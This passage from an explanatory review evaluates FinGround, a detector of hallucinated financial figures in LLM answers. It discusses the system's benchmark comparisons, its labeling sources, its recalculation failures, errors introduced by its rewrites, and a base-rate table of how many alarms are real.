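| FinGround's steps with GPT-4o | 95.0 | | |

FinGround leads SelfCheckGPT by about 19 points on comparative claims, which include revenue growth. The comparison was a little unfair to SelfCheckGPT because the researchers had it compare answers by overall similarity, which treats "Revenue grew by 13%" and "Revenue grew by 15%" as almost the same sentence. Checking whether the numbers match would have been a stronger test of SelfCheckGPT's approach.

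The paper is also unclear about whose labels the scores use. It says three financial experts labeled the answers, but elsewhere it describes the 91.4 as agreement with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o supplied the labels, its own score of 95.0 means little. The source of the labels probably doesn't affect FinGround's score much, since it got 90.8 against experts' labels on a sample of 200 answers.

The claim in the FinGround abstract that existing detectors miss 43% of computational errors is based on a test of only one such detector, FActScore, on 200 claims. FinGround caught every error in that test and had an F1 of 98.5, which seems inconsistent with its F1 of 90.2 for the same type of claim in the main results.

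### Where recalculation fails

A detector can't recalculate a growth rate without the revenue for both periods. Guo and colleagues had 24 analysts at one firm use FinGround for four weeks, on 1,847 questions. The analysts reported 27 hallucinations that FinGround had missed, and 56% of those were calculated figures whose inputs lay outside the retrieved text. FinGround probably missed more, because the analysts could report only the errors they noticed, and Guo and colleagues say that wrong calculated figures are the hardest errors for people to catch.

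Small errors are also harder to detect. On 50 claims whose figures were within 5% of the truth, FinGround caught 71.4% of the errors. A growth rate given as 14.7% instead of 15.0%, for example, is 2% too low, so recalculation with a tolerance of 0.5% should reject it. The misses therefore suggest that the system sometimes treated a calculated figure as an ordinary one or used the wrong inputs. Stricter numerical thresholds caught 89% of these errors but raised the false positive rate by 8.3 percentage points.

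When growth is slow, a fixed tolerance can also reject a properly rounded figure, such as 1.2% for 1.24%. Guo and colleagues found that cautious wording, such as "approximately", accounted for 52% of false alarms. Restated figures, like the invented company's earlier revenue, accounted for another 31%. When two filings disagree, FinGround uses the more recent one and flags the conflict for the reader, which is sensible for most questions.

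FinGround also rewrites the claims it rejects, and 4.1% of the rewritten claims contained a new error. In one case, the original answer gave the improvement in operating margin as 3.2 percentage points. Operating income had risen from $10.8 billion to $12.1 billion and revenue from $49.1 billion to $52.3 billion, so the margin went from 22.0% to 23.1%, an improvement of 1.1 points. FinGround changed the figure to 1.2 points.

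Even a perfect check of every claim wouldn't make every answer right. On FinQA, 18.6% of the claims GPT-4o made with written reasoning were classified as hallucinated. FinGround cut this to 3.6%, but accuracy rose only from 73.4% to 75.1%. About a quarter of the answers were still marked wrong, although the filing apparently supported nearly all of their claims. Some were probably marked wrong because of format mismatches or errors in FinQA's answer key. Others may have been true statements that didn't answer the question.

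### How many alarms are real

A detector's usefulness also depends on how often the model makes mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 growth rates and gets 50 of them wrong. The table applies three detectors' error rates to those 1,000 growth rates. The error rates come from different tasks, and only FinGround's come from checking answers, so the table is only an illustration.

| Detector | Wrong rates flagged | Correct rates flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
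|---|---|---|---|
| FinGround (catches 90.2%, flags 6.1% of correct claims) | 45 | 58 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 in Panda's test (100% and 95.3%) | 50 | 905 | 5% |
| Panda's fixed rules (52.8% and 0%) | 26 | 0 | 100% |

An analyst using FinGround would check 103 figures instead of 1,000 and find 45 of the 50 errors, while an analyst using GPT-4.1 would have to check almost all 1,000. If the model being checked got only 10 of the 1,000 growth rates wrong, FinGround would find nine of them and raise about 60 false alarms, so only 13% of its alarms would be real.
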